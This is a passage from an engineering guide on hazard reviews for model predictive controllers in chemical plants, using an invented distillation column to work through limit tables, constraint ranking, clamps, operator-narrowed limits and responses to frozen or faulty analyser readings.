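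The controller's engineer has to attend the review, because nobody else can explain what the program does when two limits conflict, but that engineer should not run the meeting or approve the result. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* says that the reviewers of a change are normally independent of the person who requested it. The checklist in *Management of Change System Guidelines*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, calls for every review to include someone qualified in hazard analysis. If a vendor supplies the controller, the vendor's engineer can answer questions about the program, but the plant's own staff have to judge the consequences.

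The US rule requires the company to put the process safety information in writing before the analysis starts. For a predictive controller, the team needs the drawings, a list of variables showing which loop each one belongs to, and a table that puts the operator limits, engineering limits, clamps, alarms and trips side by side. It also needs the constraint ranking, which gives the order in which the controller abandons limits when it cannot meet them all, and the fallback logic, which describes what happens to each setpoint when the controller stops or loses a reading. The existing HAZOP also helps, as do records of how often operators have intervened and safety systems have acted, which the IChemE Safety Centre suggests for its own method.

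The most useful document is probably the gain matrix, which shows the final change in each controlled variable when a manipulated variable moves by one unit. For the invented column, the matrix needs new pressure figures. Suppose the top pressure is 920 kPa at the original 12 t/h of steam, and reflux has no lasting effect on pressure.

| | 1 t/h more steam | 1 t/h more reflux |
| --- | --- | --- |
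| Butane in the bottom product | −0.25 points | +0.02 points |
| Top pressure | +25 kPa | No change |

The hazard review is hard to time because the gain matrix comes from the step test, when the project is already well advanced. Olsen recommends holding it before the design is final and before anyone buys materials, so that the team can still design out hazards. One possible solution is to follow HSE's stages for a modification, which include a coarse HAZOP on block diagrams, a full HAZOP on frozen drawings, a check that the actions are complete in both hardware and software, and a check before commissioning.

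For a predictive controller, the coarse study would follow the functional design, when the team has a list of variables and can still remove one. It should also cover the step test, because the appendix to the US rule counts experiments and temporary changes as changes. On the invented column, a step test that cut steam by 1 t/h would raise butane from 0.8% to 1.05%, putting it over the limit before the controller exists. The full study would come after the engineers have settled the model, limits and ranking, but before the controller writes anything to the plant, so that there is time to change the configuration and retest it. No source describes this two-part arrangement for a predictive controller.

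### Variables and functions in place of pipes

The NSW Department of Planning confines the discussion of each guide word in an ordinary HAZOP to one pipe, the vessels at its ends and the equipment in between. This works because fluids travel through pipes, so a disturbance in one section usually reaches the next through a visible connection.

A predictive controller adds connections that are not on the drawing. The butane analyser, the steam valve and the reflux valve are on three different pipes, so the review would probably discuss them separately, but a false butane reading would make the controller move both valves.

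It makes more sense to study one variable at a time, using the gain matrix to see how the variables are connected. The steam column lists everything a steam move will affect, and the butane row lists everything the controller can use to correct butane. Some failures, such as a poor choice between conflicting limits, can't be traced to a single variable, so the team also has to study the controller's functions. The guide words below extend the familiar "no", "more", "less" and "wrong", and the additions are suggestions rather than established practice.

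| Unit of study | Guide words |
| --- | --- |
| Each manipulated variable | More, less, no update, too fast |
| Each controlled variable | Reads high, reads low, no update, wrong limit |
| Forecast | Wrong size, wrong direction, wrong timing |
| Choice of targets | Wrong constraint dropped, wrong cost, target keeps moving |
| Writing setpoints | Wrong loop, wrong units, not accepted |
| Handing back control | Too late, unannounced, at a bad setting |
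| Working beside other controllers | Opposing, duplicating, one missing |

### Four worksheet rows for the column

Each row below starts with the column at the controller's target of 10.4 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux, with butane at 1.0% and pressure at 880 kPa, except the second, where the column is still moving toward that target. The engineers have ranked pressure above butane, which seems the cautious choice. The laboratory sample and the second controller are also invented.

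| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action and owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More steam | Analyser reads 1 point too high | Steam rises to 13.2 t/h, where pressure reaches 950 kPa. Butane falls to 0.3%. Wasted steam, no hazard | Pressure alarm, trip and relief valve | Compare analyser with laboratory sample (instrument technician) |
| No update | Butane reading freezes at 0.9% | Steam falls to 8 t/h. Butane reaches 1.6%, with vapour at the tank | Daily laboratory sample | Detect a frozen reading and stop using it (control engineer) |
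| Wrong constraint dropped | Hot weather weakens the condenser and adds 80 kPa | Controller cuts steam to 10.0 t/h to protect pressure. Butane reaches 1.1% | Daily laboratory sample | Reconsider the ranking (process engineer) |
| Two controllers opposing | A second controller saves steam at the feed heater | Steam reaches its 14 t/h ceiling with butane still at 1.07% | Operator may notice steam at its ceiling | Give one controller both steam flows, or limit the second (control engineer) |

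A frozen reading can do as much harm as an analyser that reads far too low. The controller still has 0.1 points of room, so it cuts steam by 0.4 t/h and forecasts 1.0% butane. The reading stays at 0.9%, so the error correction treats the difference as model error and shifts the forecast down, which creates another 0.1 points of room. The controller keeps cutting steam in this way until it reaches the 8 t/h minimum.

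In the fourth row, both controllers work exactly as their engineers intended. Suppose a richer feed adds 0.25 points of butane, which the column's controller could normally remove with 1 t/h more steam. The second controller holds the total steam use of the reboiler and the feed heater constant, so it takes a tonne away from the heater for every tonne the reboiler gains. If each tonne at the heater is worth 0.20 points of butane, the result is:

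```
change in butane = −0.25 × (reboiler steam) − 0.20 × (heater steam)
heater steam     = −(reboiler steam)
change in butane = −0.05 × (reboiler steam)
```

The second controller cancels four fifths of every correction. Removing 0.25 points would now take 5 t/h more steam at the reboiler, but the ceiling allows only 3.6 t/h more. The total heat stays about the same, so pressure hardly changes and no alarm sounds. Neither controller's gain matrix would show this interaction on its own, so someone has to bring a list of the other controllers nearby to the review.

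The third row shows why the team cannot close each action separately. An alarm, a trip and a relief valve protect against high pressure, while butane has only a daily sample. At 960 kPa the column is still 40 kPa below the alarm, so it would be better to let the pressure rise a little and keep butane within its limit. The process engineer therefore reverses the ranking, which had put pressure first.

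That change means the first row needs to be reviewed again. The pressure limit no longer caps the steam flow at 13.2 t/h, so an analyser that reads high can now push the flow to 14 t/h and the pressure to 970 kPa. In hot weather the pressure would reach 1,050 kPa, which is above the alarm and only 50 kPa below the trip. A second pressure limit at 980 kPa, ranked above butane, would cap the steam flow at 11.2 t/h in such weather and still leave room to protect the tank.

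## Reviewing limits and clamps

With the second pressure limit at 980 kPa, the invented column has five pressures at which something should happen: the controller's two limits, the alarm, the trip and the relief valve. Different people chose these numbers, probably years apart. *Operational Limits*, a white paper from the control-system supplier Emerson, notes that one variable may have several boundaries at once, each with its own owner and conditions. The review team needs to see all five pressures in one table to check that they are in the right order and far enough apart.

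### From the target to the relief valve

The table below lists the bounds from innermost to outermost. The target comes from the pressure example later in this section, and the safe operating limit of 1,050 kPa is introduced here. The clamp is on steam because a clamp can only restrict a value the controller writes, and this controller doesn't write a pressure setpoint. No single standard prescribes this division of duties, which is an inference about what would be sensible.

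| Bound | Value | Who sets it | Who may change it | What happens when the column reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 905 kPa | The controller calculates it | Nobody directly | Normal operation |
| Operator limit | 950 kPa | Panel operator | Panel operator, up to the engineering limit | Controller cuts steam, unless a higher-ranked limit prevents it |
| Engineering limit | 980 kPa | Control engineer | Control engineer, through management of change | Controller cuts steam even if butane rises |
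| Clamp | Steam at 8 and 14 t/h | Control and process engineers | The same engineers, through management of change | Steam loop accepts no setpoint beyond it |
| Alarm | 1,000 kPa | Process engineer | Process engineer, through management of change | Operator responds |
| Safe operating limit | 1,050 kPa | Process and inspection engineers | The same engineers, after a hazard review | Operator takes a prescribed action at once |
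| Trip | 1,100 kPa | Safety system engineer | Safety system engineer, after a hazard review | Safety instrumented system shuts off the steam |
| Relief valve | 1,200 kPa | Designer of the relief system | Designer, by redesigning the system | Valve opens |

The engineering limit here is the highest value an operator can enter for the operator limit, and the controller also gives it priority over butane. In some products, an engineer may have to set up pressure as two separate controlled variables to get both functions.

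Software can sometimes change an operator limit too. *Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC en una planta*, a Seville thesis by Cuadrado Alvarado, reproduces AspenTech's list of settings for its DMCplus controller. One setting applies if a variable is outside its operator limit when an optimiser that coordinates several controllers disconnects. It lets the software move the operator limit to the variable's present value, but never past the engineering limit. If the column were at 965 kPa, its operator limit of 950 kPa would become 965, and at 990 kPa it would become 980, the engineering limit. The setting avoids a sudden correction and is off by default. If a plant turns it on, someone has to be responsible for restoring the old limit.

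The safe operating limit depends on the equipment. The usual reference for such limits is API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), or recommended practice 584, which aims to prevent unexpected damage that could cause leaks. It classifies limits by how soon the damage follows. Beyond a critical limit, equipment typically deteriorates within hours or days, according to Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020), while a standard limit allows weeks or months. Specialists use informational limits to track long-term damage. According to Davis's *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, some companies call a critical limit a safe operating limit, and an operator who sees it exceeded must act immediately. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, would also have engineers assess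 whether the equipment is still fit for service.

Standard limits are awkward for a predictive controller because they usually include a duration. In Davis's example of an overheated heater tube, the controller's limit is only a temperature and does not account for how long the tube has been above it, so the engineer must either choose a lower temperature or add a timer. Inspectioneering also warns that staying within the limits makes degradation predictable, but not necessarily slow.

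### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp still works if someone enters a wrong limit in the predictive controller, because the base control system enforces the clamp. Rockwell Automation's *Limits view parameters* describes a clamp on a controller's output that holds the output at the limit and sets an alarm when a request goes beyond it. A clamp on a setpoint should also set an alarm, since otherwise nobody may notice that the predictive controller is sending setpoints beyond the limit.

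The controller's own limits must agree with the clamps. Siemens instructs users of its controller to link the manual-mode limits to the setpoint limits of the basic loops, and to make the automatic-mode limits equal to those or narrower. The link stops the controller from planning moves that a loop would reject. But with the link, one wrong entry in the basic loop changes both limits, so the team should not count them as two separate checks.

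Without such a link, the two can end up with different values. Suppose an engineer lowers the column's steam clamp to 13 t/h but leaves the controller's limit at 14. The controller raises its setpoint to 14 while the loop stays at 13. When the pressure starts to rise, the controller cuts its setpoint by 0.2 t/h a minute, the most its rate limit allows. For the first five minutes these cuts do nothing, because the setpoint is still above the clamp. If the pressure is rising by 10 kPa a minute, it gains 50 kPa in that time.

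To prevent this, Siemens feeds each loop's actual setpoint back to the controller, and DMCplus reads a code for each manipulated variable that shows whether it can still move up, down or both ways. If a plant cannot supply that code, AspenTech's instructions are to warn operations and engineering staff that the protection is missing.

Fixed clamps also check each setpoint by itself, which is a problem when the hazard depends on two of them. In the invented column, the least steam that keeps butane at or below 1.0% depends on the reflux:

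```
minimum steam = 11.2 + 0.08 × (reflux − 50)
```

That gives 10.4 t/h at a reflux of 40 t/h and 12.0 at 60. In the hot weather that adds 80 kPa, the most steam that keeps the pressure at or below the alarm is also 12.0 t/h. Fixed clamps that guaranteed both results at every reflux flow would therefore have to hold steam at exactly 12.0, so the controller could not adjust it. The actual clamps of 8 and 14 t/h leave plenty of room for adjustment, but they allow butane to reach 2.0%, or the pressure to reach 1,050 kPa on a hot day. The base control system could instead calculate a moving minimum from the formula. That would catch the stuck reflux valve if the calculation used the measured flow rather than the setpoint. However, the formula uses the same gains as the controller, so an error in the gains would affect both.

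Rate limits restrict how far a setpoint can move in each cycle. All the products that Qin and Badgwell (2003) surveyed have them, mainly to prevent violent moves. On the column, a limit of 0.2 t/h a minute means that a false signal would take 18 minutes to drive steam from 10.4 to 14 t/h, so an operator might have time to notice. The limit also slows the correct response. Each tonne per hour of steam adds 25 kPa, so cutting 0.2 t/h a minute can remove only 5 kPa a minute. To offset an upset that adds 10 kPa a minute, the controller would need to cut steam twice as fast. One option is to allow faster cuts than increases, although fast cuts also raise butane faster.

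The units can make a mistake in these limits hard to see. Siemens' controller takes the limits in units per second and displays two decimal places by default. A limit of 0.2 t/h per minute is 0.0033 t/h per second, which would appear as 0.00. Unless the engineer has changed the display format, this slow limit looks the same as one that allows no movement.

A hard rate limit can also conflict with a hard limit on the setpoint. MathWorks, which makes control design software, describes this happening after manual operation. Suppose an operator raises the column's steam to 15 t/h by hand and then switches the controller on. The controller must bring steam back to 14 t/h in the next cycle but may change it by only 0.2 t/h, so it can't satisfy both limits. The engineer can avoid this by making one of the limits soft. The team should ask what the program does if both are hard, because stopping and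 moving too fast have different consequences.

### Which limit gives way

The butane maximum is a soft limit, which the controller may break at a penalty. Limits on setpoints are hard, but if safety limits on controlled variables were hard too, a large disturbance could leave the controller with no permitted moves. Qin and Badgwell also warn that rigidly enforcing such a limit can make the control unstable on processes that first respond in the wrong direction. Only three of the products they surveyed offered hard limits on controlled variables. Two of those products ranked the limits so that the program could drop the least important ones when it had no solution.

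Ranking is also common for soft limits. The DMCplus version in the survey dealt with the most important variables first and never sacrificed their performance to improve a less important one. This is safe if the order is right. Reyes-Lúa, Zotică and Skogestad, in *Optimal Operation with Changing Active Constraint Regions using Classical Advanced Control*, suggest writing a priority list of constraints as a design step, although their paper is about simpler control structures. A hazard team could review that list before anyone enters it in the controller.

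Suppose that in summer the invented column's customers want no more than 0.4% butane in the bottom product. This is a quality limit. The 1.0% maximum protects the tank and stays in place. The new specification applies in the same hot weather that weakens the condenser. With reflux at 40 t/h, the column then follows these two lines:

```
pressure = 1,000 + 25 × (steam − 12)
butane   = 0.6 − 0.25 × (steam − 12)
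```

Meeting the specification takes 12.8 t/h of steam, while the 980 kPa limit allows only 11.2. The ranking determines what the controller does.

| Order of protection | Steam | Pressure | Butane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butane 0.4%, pressure 980 kPa | 12.8 t/h | 1,020 kPa | 0.4% |
| Pressure 980 kPa, butane 1.0%, butane 0.4%, pressure 950 kPa | 11.2 t/h | 980 kPa | 0.8% |
| Pressure 980 kPa, butane 1.0%, pressure 950 kPa, butane 0.4% | 10.4 t/h | 960 kPa | 1.0% |

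With quality first, the column makes good product at 1,020 kPa, with the alarm sounding and 80 kPa left before the trip. The controller is doing what its engineer configured. The choice of that order may be understandable, because off-specification product costs money every time and dangerous pressures are rare. The other two orders both put the safety limits first. They differ in whether the room left within those limits goes to product quality or to pressure, and the plant can reasonably choose either.

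Controllers that use weights instead of ranks spread the violation across the limits. Suppose an engineer decides that 10 kPa too much pressure is as bad as 0.1 points too much butane, and gives pressure a further weight W:

```
minimise   W × (pressure above 980 / 10)² + (butane above 0.4 / 0.1)²
```

With W at 1, the best compromise is 12.0 t/h of steam, which gives 1,000 kPa and 0.6% butane. This breaks both limits and puts the column at its alarm. To keep the pressure within 2 kPa of its limit, W would have to be 19. Few people could see that from a list of weights, and Qin and Badgwell say that turning control requirements into a consistent set of weights is hard for a large problem. A ranked list is much easier for a hazard team to check.

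Siemens' simulated chemical plant avoids this conflict for its most dangerous variables. Its five controlled variables have weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 2, with the highest two on production rate and product composition. Reactor pressure and temperature are instead setpoints that the controller moves within a narrow band for safety reasons, so no weight on production can push them outside it. The band restricts only the setpoints, so the basic loops still have to hold the actual pressure and temperature. A separate shutdown protects against a runaway reaction.

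Default values also need checking. In the DMCplus option that optimises several controllers together, limits are ranked from 1 (most important) to 999. A variable's upper and lower limits have separate ranks, but both default to 10, so a safety limit has the same rank as a quality specification unless someone changes it. The software also records when it "gave up" on a limit to find a solution. In *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, which draws on work at Chevron Phillips Chemical, Perry (2019) recommends sending operators a message or alarm when this happens. This would be especially useful for butane on the invented column, where no other alarm would sound.

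### Running closer to the pressure limit

During one period, the invented column has a rich feed and needs all the steam the pressure limit allows. Before the controller was installed, the pressure varied with a standard deviation of 15 kPa. The controller reduces this to 5 kPa. If the target stays three standard deviations below the 950 kPa limit, the target rises from 905 to 935 kPa.

Now suppose an upset raises the pressure by 10 kPa a minute, and neither the controller nor the operator responds.

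| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 15 kPa | 5 kPa |
| Target | 905 kPa | 935 kPa |
| Time to the alarm at 1,000 kPa | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Time to the trip at 1,100 kPa | 19.5 minutes | 16.5 minutes |

All three lost minutes come before the alarm, so they affect only an attentive operator who might have noticed the rise earlier. Every operator still has ten minutes between the alarm and the trip, the band that Emerson calls the safety margin.

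That attention may be less available than before. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), the systems integrator Richard McCormick says that predictive control removes the "safety cushion" operators used to keep between the process and its real limits. He adds that operators soon lose their feel for how far to move a setpoint when the controller is out of service, and that predictive control is not designed for abnormal situations. Boder is less worried, and compares predictive control to cruise control set at 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway, where the driver can take over if traffic slows. The comparison is fair for ordinary disturbances, but unlike a driver watching the road, a panel operator may be busy with another unit.

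In this example, upsets cause the alarms and trips, so the controller has to prevent some upsets, or make them smaller, to make up for the lost time. Steadier pressure between upsets would hardly reduce the number of alarms. The alarm was 6.3 standard deviations above the old target and is 13 above the new one. If the variation follows a normal distribution, ordinary variation would practically never reach the alarm in either case.

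A simple model shows how many. Assume that small upsets are common and large ones rare, following an exponential distribution in which the average upset adds m kPa. Moving the target up by 30 kPa then changes the number that reach the trip by this factor:

```
trips after / trips before = (1 − f) × e^(30/m)
```

Here f is the fraction of upsets that the controller prevents. If the average upset, m, is 40 kPa, the factor e^(30/m) is 2.1, and the controller must prevent 53% of upsets to keep trips at their old rate. If the average is 100 kPa, it must prevent 26%. A plant could estimate m from its own pressure records. After start-up, it could follow Emerson's advice to track how often, and for how long, the process runs between the alarm and trip points.

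The controller can also slow an upset that it doesn't prevent. If it starts cutting steam immediately, at 0.2 t/h a minute, and each cut takes effect at once, the pressure rises by only 5 kPa a minute. The column then takes 13 minutes to reach the alarm from 935 kPa, longer than the 9.5 minutes it had before with nobody responding. Real steam cuts take time to work, so the actual time would be shorter. The controller provides no benefit if the upset also stops it, or if steam can't correct the cause of the upset.

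The higher target does have one safety benefit on this column, which a team that looked only at pressure would miss. Another 30 kPa allows another 1.2 t/h of steam, which lowers butane by 0.3 points. Butane has no trip, so keeping it away from the tank might be worth giving up three minutes of pressure margin.

Steadier pressure could also give the operator more time. With a standard deviation of 5 kPa, the plant could lower the alarm to 970 kPa with little risk of false alarms. The operator would then have 13 minutes between the alarm and the trip, three more than before. But the controller is allowed to use pressures up to 980 kPa on hot days, so the plant would have to lower that limit too. With the limit at 960 kPa, the plant would have just enough steam in hot weather to hold butane at 1.0%.

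The full move to 935 seems hard to justify on the first day, because nobody yet knows how many upsets the controller will prevent. A target of 920 would give up only 1.5 minutes and still provide half the gain. The plant could raise it later if the records supported that.

### Pinched limits and who may change them

All of this assumes that the controller is free to move between the limits in its table. Boder describes a refinery's catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, where the controllers had lost that freedom. Several controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator, a debutaniser and other distillation columns under one optimiser, which somebody had switched off. When Boder investigated, nearly all the basic controllers were at a limit. Over time, the operators had pinched, or narrowed, most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of those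 on product quality, valve positions and safety, until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. Boder calls this the most common problem with multivariable controllers and has seen it in petrochemical plants too. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* also reports that operators often pinch controller limits or disable the controller.

Operators may have good reasons for narrowing the limits. Perry says that when they do so to prevent poor control, the problem usually comes from a design fault or a poor or missing part of the model, rather than from poor tuning. Loosening the limits without finding that fault would bring the bad moves back.

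Other pinched limits are left over from an old problem. In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) studied a cracker column at the Slovnaft refinery whose controller handles 47 variables. They compared each documented limit with the one operators had entered. Operators had usually changed a limit to steady the process during a disturbance. At one point in two days of data, seven limits were restricting the column, and three of them differed from the documents. Operators restored one after 12 hours, while the other two needed further investigation. The team's software ranks changed limits by their effect on the plant's economic objective and recommends which to restore. A safety review would need a different ranking, because operators sometimes relax limits too, and a relaxed limit may well be profitable.

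Pinching the limits makes some accidents less likely and others more likely. Suppose an operator holds the invented column's steam between 11.9 and 12.1 t/h and its reflux between 49.5 and 50.5. This narrow range is a good last defence against a false reading, because the controller can raise butane to only 0.835%. But if a richer feed adds 0.25 percentage points of butane, the controller can remove only 0.035 points, and butane settles at 1.015%. The screen still shows the controller as on, so the operator may assume it is correcting for the richer feed.

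Pinching the setpoint limits can also override the ranking, even when the change looks cautious on the screen. Suppose an operator raises the minimum steam to 13 t/h to deal with a rich feed and leaves it there. When hot weather arrives, the pressure settles at 1,025 kPa, above the alarm. The 980 kPa pressure limit ranks first among the controlled variables, but the steam minimum is a hard limit, so the controller cannot cut steam below it to lower the pressure.

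Boder describes two schools of thought on whether operators should be able to make such changes. Most plants let them change the limits on both manipulated and controlled variables and drop noncritical variables. This is useful when an operator knows about something the controller doesn't measure, such as a leak or work on a pump. Reviewers then have to assume that operators could set any limit as far out as its engineering limit, or pinch any pair of limits together.

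A few sites lock most of the limits and let operators change only the essential ones and switch the controller on or off. Operators can't pinch the locked limits, and Boder argues that if they switch the controller off, engineers have to deal with the real problem. Boder also worries that locking limits discourages good operators from thinking about constraints. The safety drawback is that an operator with a small problem may have to turn off the whole controller, which leaves the column where it was, perhaps with no margin on butane. Boder notes that operators already tend to switch off an entire controller rather than isolate the fault, especially if the controller is large. Dividing the controller into smaller parts would help.

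A mixed rule seems safer than either, although no source proposes one. Operators could tighten limits on controlled variables freely and relax them as far as the engineering limit. For setpoints, the software could require a minimum gap, say 2 t/h between the high and low steam limits, and message the control engineer if an operator needs to go below it. The plant would also need a rule for returning temporary limits to their normal values after start-up.

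### Judging a limit table

No standard appears to offer a checklist for a predictive controller's limit table. The checklist below is inferred from this section's sources and worked examples, except for the question about instrument ranges, which is ordinary engineering practice.

| Question for the team | Sign of a bad table |
| --- | --- |
| Are the bounds in the right order, with enough time between them in the fastest credible upset? | The engineering limit is above the alarm, or two bounds have the same value |
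| Does each number have an owner and a written reason? | The reason is blank, or is "as before" |
| Do the controller's limits agree with the clamps? | The controller can ask for 14 t/h and the loop stops at 13 |
| What is the worst combination of setpoints that the clamps allow? | Someone has checked each setpoint only by itself |
| Do safety limits rank above quality and cost? | Every rank is at its default, or a product specification comes first |
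| Can the controller move fast enough to counter an upset? | A rate limit reads 0.00, or nobody has compared it with an upset |
| Do the limits suit every feed and season? | One set of values covers the whole year. Perry suggests starting values for each type of feed |
| Can the instruments read past the alarm and the trip? | The pressure transmitter's range ends at 1,000 kPa |
| Who finds out when the controller gives up a limit? | Only the controller's own log records it |
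| How far are today's limits from the documented ones? | High and low limits nearly meet, or many operator limits are at their engineering limits |

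## Reviewing bad inputs and loss of the controller

A limit protects the column only if the controller compares it with an accurate reading. Even if the butane maximum ranks above every other limit, it has no effect when the analyser reads 0.8% and the product contains 1.3%. The review team therefore has to ask how each input could be wrong, and what happens if a loop stops following the controller or the controller itself stops. Vendors' manuals describe many of the usual tests and responses as product features. No public source shows a hazard team reviewing them as a set, so the choices for the invented column are inferences.

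### Kinds of bad input

Each reading reaches the controller with a status flag, but the flag identifies only some faults. Most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed treated a sensor as faulty only when it failed completely and its reading fell outside preset limits. They generally did not detect a large bias or a drift within those limits. Newer software may do better, but a team should probably assume it has the same limitation until someone demonstrates otherwise.

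| Kind of bad input | Usual test | Usual response | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | No value arrives | Use the model's prediction for a set time | The prediction may go wrong sooner |
| Flagged faulty | The instrument or base control system sends a bad status | Use the prediction, then drop the variable or stop the controller | The flag itself may be wrong |
| Out of range | The value is outside its validity limits | Treat it as missing | A real emergency can look like a fault |
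| Spiking | The value changes faster than the process can | Hold the last value for a few cycles | Some real upsets are fast |
| Frozen | The value stays the same for a set time | Use the prediction or stop the controller | A steady process also looks frozen |
| Stale | Too long has passed since the last new result | Use the prediction between results, then drop the variable | Copies of an old result can pass as new |
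| Drifting | Laboratory samples or a second instrument disagree | Recalibrate, usually by hand | The test may take days |
| Inferential outside its valid range | Its inputs are outside the data that engineers built it from | Go back to the analyser or laboratory | The result still looks normal |

The tests for missing, flagged, out-of-range and stale readings are product features. The rest are ordinary instrument practice or inferences from it.

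Out-of-range readings need particular care because the process may really be out of range. If the column's pressure rises above the transmitter's limit of 1,000 kPa, a controller that discards the reading as faulty will stop cutting steam when the cut is most needed. ISA Interchange, a blog from the International Society of Automation, describes two treatments for improper data: clamp it at the limit, or reject it and warn the operator. Clamping is safer for high pressure, because a reading held at 1,000 kPa still makes the controller cut steam. Rejection is safer for a butane reading below zero, because clamping it at zero would show the controller a full point of room that doesn't exist.

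*A complex DCS quandary* (Control, 2024) describes a fired heater that came close to burning because of a bad input. During a busy start-up on fuel gas of varying richness, the measured temperature went off the top of its scale. The loop switched to manual and held its last output, as its default settings required. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and nobody noticed the change of mode. The article adds that some instruments now mark a reading as "uncertain" once it passes its configured scale, even though the sensor is still accurate, and that control loops treat uncertain readings as bad by default.

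Drift is hard to detect because the reading never looks wrong. An analyser that drifts down by 0.01 points a day reads 0.2 points low after twenty days, and comparing one minute's reading with the next will not reveal the error. An inferential estimate can be wrong in the same unnoticed way, for example if a plant estimates butane from the temperature at the bottom of the column without correcting for pressure. If the condenser weakens and the pressure rises, the liquid boils at a higher temperature. The estimate is then lower than the product's actual butane content, and the controller cuts steam in response.

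### The frozen analyser

The hypothetical column starts at its original 12 t/h of steam, with 0.8% butane in the bottom product. An operator has fixed reflux at 50 t/h, so the controller can cut steam only until butane reaches 1.0%, which should happen at 11.2 t/h. The analyser normally reports every minute, but it has just stuck at 0.8%. The penalty on moves limits the controller to cuts of 0.1 t/h a minute, half its rate limit. These calculations ignore the column's dynamics by assuming that each cut takes full effect at once.

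As with the reading frozen at 0.9% in the worksheet, the error correction cancels each forecast rise in butane, as it would for a leaner feed, so the controller always has 0.2 points of room and keeps cutting. After t minutes:

```
steam              = 12 − 0.1 × t        (stopping at 8 t/h)
true butane        = 0.8 + 0.025 × t
error correction b = −0.025 × t
```

| Minutes | Steam | Analyser | True butane | Error correction | Pressure |
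| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 t/h | 0.8% | 0.80% | 0 | 920 kPa |
| 8 | 11.2 t/h | 0.8% | 1.00% | −0.20 | 900 kPa |
| 10 | 11.0 t/h | 0.8% | 1.05% | −0.25 | 895 kPa |
| 20 | 10.0 t/h | 0.8% | 1.30% | −0.50 | 870 kPa |
| 40 | 8.0 t/h | 0.8% | 1.80% | −1.00 | 820 kPa |

The cuts continue for 40 minutes, until steam reaches its 8 t/h minimum. True butane is then 0.8 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.8%. A freeze test that acts after the reading has not changed for 20 minutes stops the rise at 1.3%. Clamping steam at a minimum of 11 t/h stops it at 1.05%, without needing to detect the fault.

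With reflux at 50 t/h, that clamp wastes no steam, because the correct target is 11.2 t/h. With reflux at 40 t/h, the correct target is 10.4 t/h, so the clamp would waste 0.6 t/h of steam for as long as the analyser worked. Plant staff have to decide whether the protection is worth that much steam. A quicker freeze test would waste no steam, but a butane reading might stay the same for several minutes on a calm day, and operators soon distrust a test that keeps stopping a healthy controller.

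The error correction gives an earlier warning. The DMCplus settings that Cuadrado Alvarado reproduces include a running total of the prediction error, which AspenTech recommends monitoring because it shows persistent errors better than the latest error does. In McMillan and Weiner's *Model Predictive Control*, the consultant Mark Darby also suggests plotting the correction as a sign of the model's accuracy. On the column, an alarm at 0.2 points would sound after eight minutes, just as butane reached its limit. A leaner feed could set off the same alarm, but the correction would then stop growing once the feed settled, whereas a frozen analyser makes it grow with every steam cut. However, DMCplus restarts the total whenever it reinitialises its predictions, which can erase the evidence.

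Pressure is a second clue. It falls from 920 to 820 kPa, as the model predicts for a 4 t/h drop in steam. So the steam really has fallen and the column is responding, but the butane reading is not.

An analyser that works correctly but slowly can cause a small version of the same fault. The composition analysers in Siemens' simulated plant report every 6 or 15 minutes, plus a delay. If the butane analyser reported every ten minutes and the controller treated each repeated value as new, the controller would cut 1.0 t/h between results and push butane to 1.05%. Qin and Badgwell describe the usual remedy, which is to skip the error correction until a new result arrives. The controller would then stop cutting when its forecast reached 1.0%. A counter disables control of the variable if too many cycles pass without a result.

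Targets from an optimiser can also go stale. The default age limit for a target in DMCplus is 3,000 minutes, or just over two days, which is a long time if the feed has changed since the target was set.

### What each response risks

For a basic loop with a bad input, ISA Interchange lists options including holding the last good value, using a default value, switching to manual and stopping the process. A predictive controller has similar options, but their effects are less obvious because the controller also acts to save steam. Suppose the butane analyser fails outright while the steam flow is 12 t/h, and the instrument flags the fault.

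| Response | Steam | Butane | Butane if a richer feed adds 0.25 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last value | 8.0 t/h | 1.8% | 2.05% |
| Use the prediction | 11.2 t/h | 1.0% | 1.25% |
| Drop the variable | 8.0 t/h | 1.8% | 2.05% |
| Stop the controller | 12.0 t/h | 0.8% | 1.05% |

Holding the last value has the same effect as a frozen analyser if the controller keeps correcting its forecast from the held value. This does little harm during a two-minute spike, because butane would rise by only 0.05 points in that time.

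Dropping the variable gives the same bad result because it also removes the butane limit, which was the only thing that kept the controller from saving more steam.

Using the model's prediction in place of a failed measurement keeps the limit in force. According to Qin and Badgwell, DMCplus and Honeywell's RMPCT both do this when a noncritical controlled variable fails. Emerson's *DeltaV Predict and DeltaV PredictPro* (2024) describes control with simulated values as an option. The prediction is not corrected by feedback, so it will not reflect a richer feed. RMPCT also drops the variable from its control objective after a specified time. If that removed the limit too, butane on the invented column would stay near 1.0% for that period and then climb to 1.8%.

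In *"Disable" constraint variable in MPC-Pro*, a question on Emerson's user forum, John describes a controller that minimises fuel to a fired heater within limits on stack emissions. The emissions sampling system periodically spends about five minutes calibrating or blowing its lines clear, and the base control system holds the last reading meanwhile. If that reading was a brief peak, the controller responds to a peak that has already passed. Lou Heavner advised simulating the variable if the model was reasonable and the outage would be shorter than the time the process takes to settle, and removing it otherwise. John chose removal because the site's carbon monoxide models were "a little dicey".

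That advice keeps the controller running, and for five minutes it hardly matters what the controller does. But the advice doesn't suit a limit that protects against a hazard. The longer the butane analyser is out, the further the controller can cut steam without a butane reading, so a long outage is the worst time to drop the variable. According to the forum replies, engineers can't change this setting while the controller is running, so the team has to choose it beforehand. James Beall also recalled a software version in which the simulation time setting did not work as its manual described, so that setting is worth testing.

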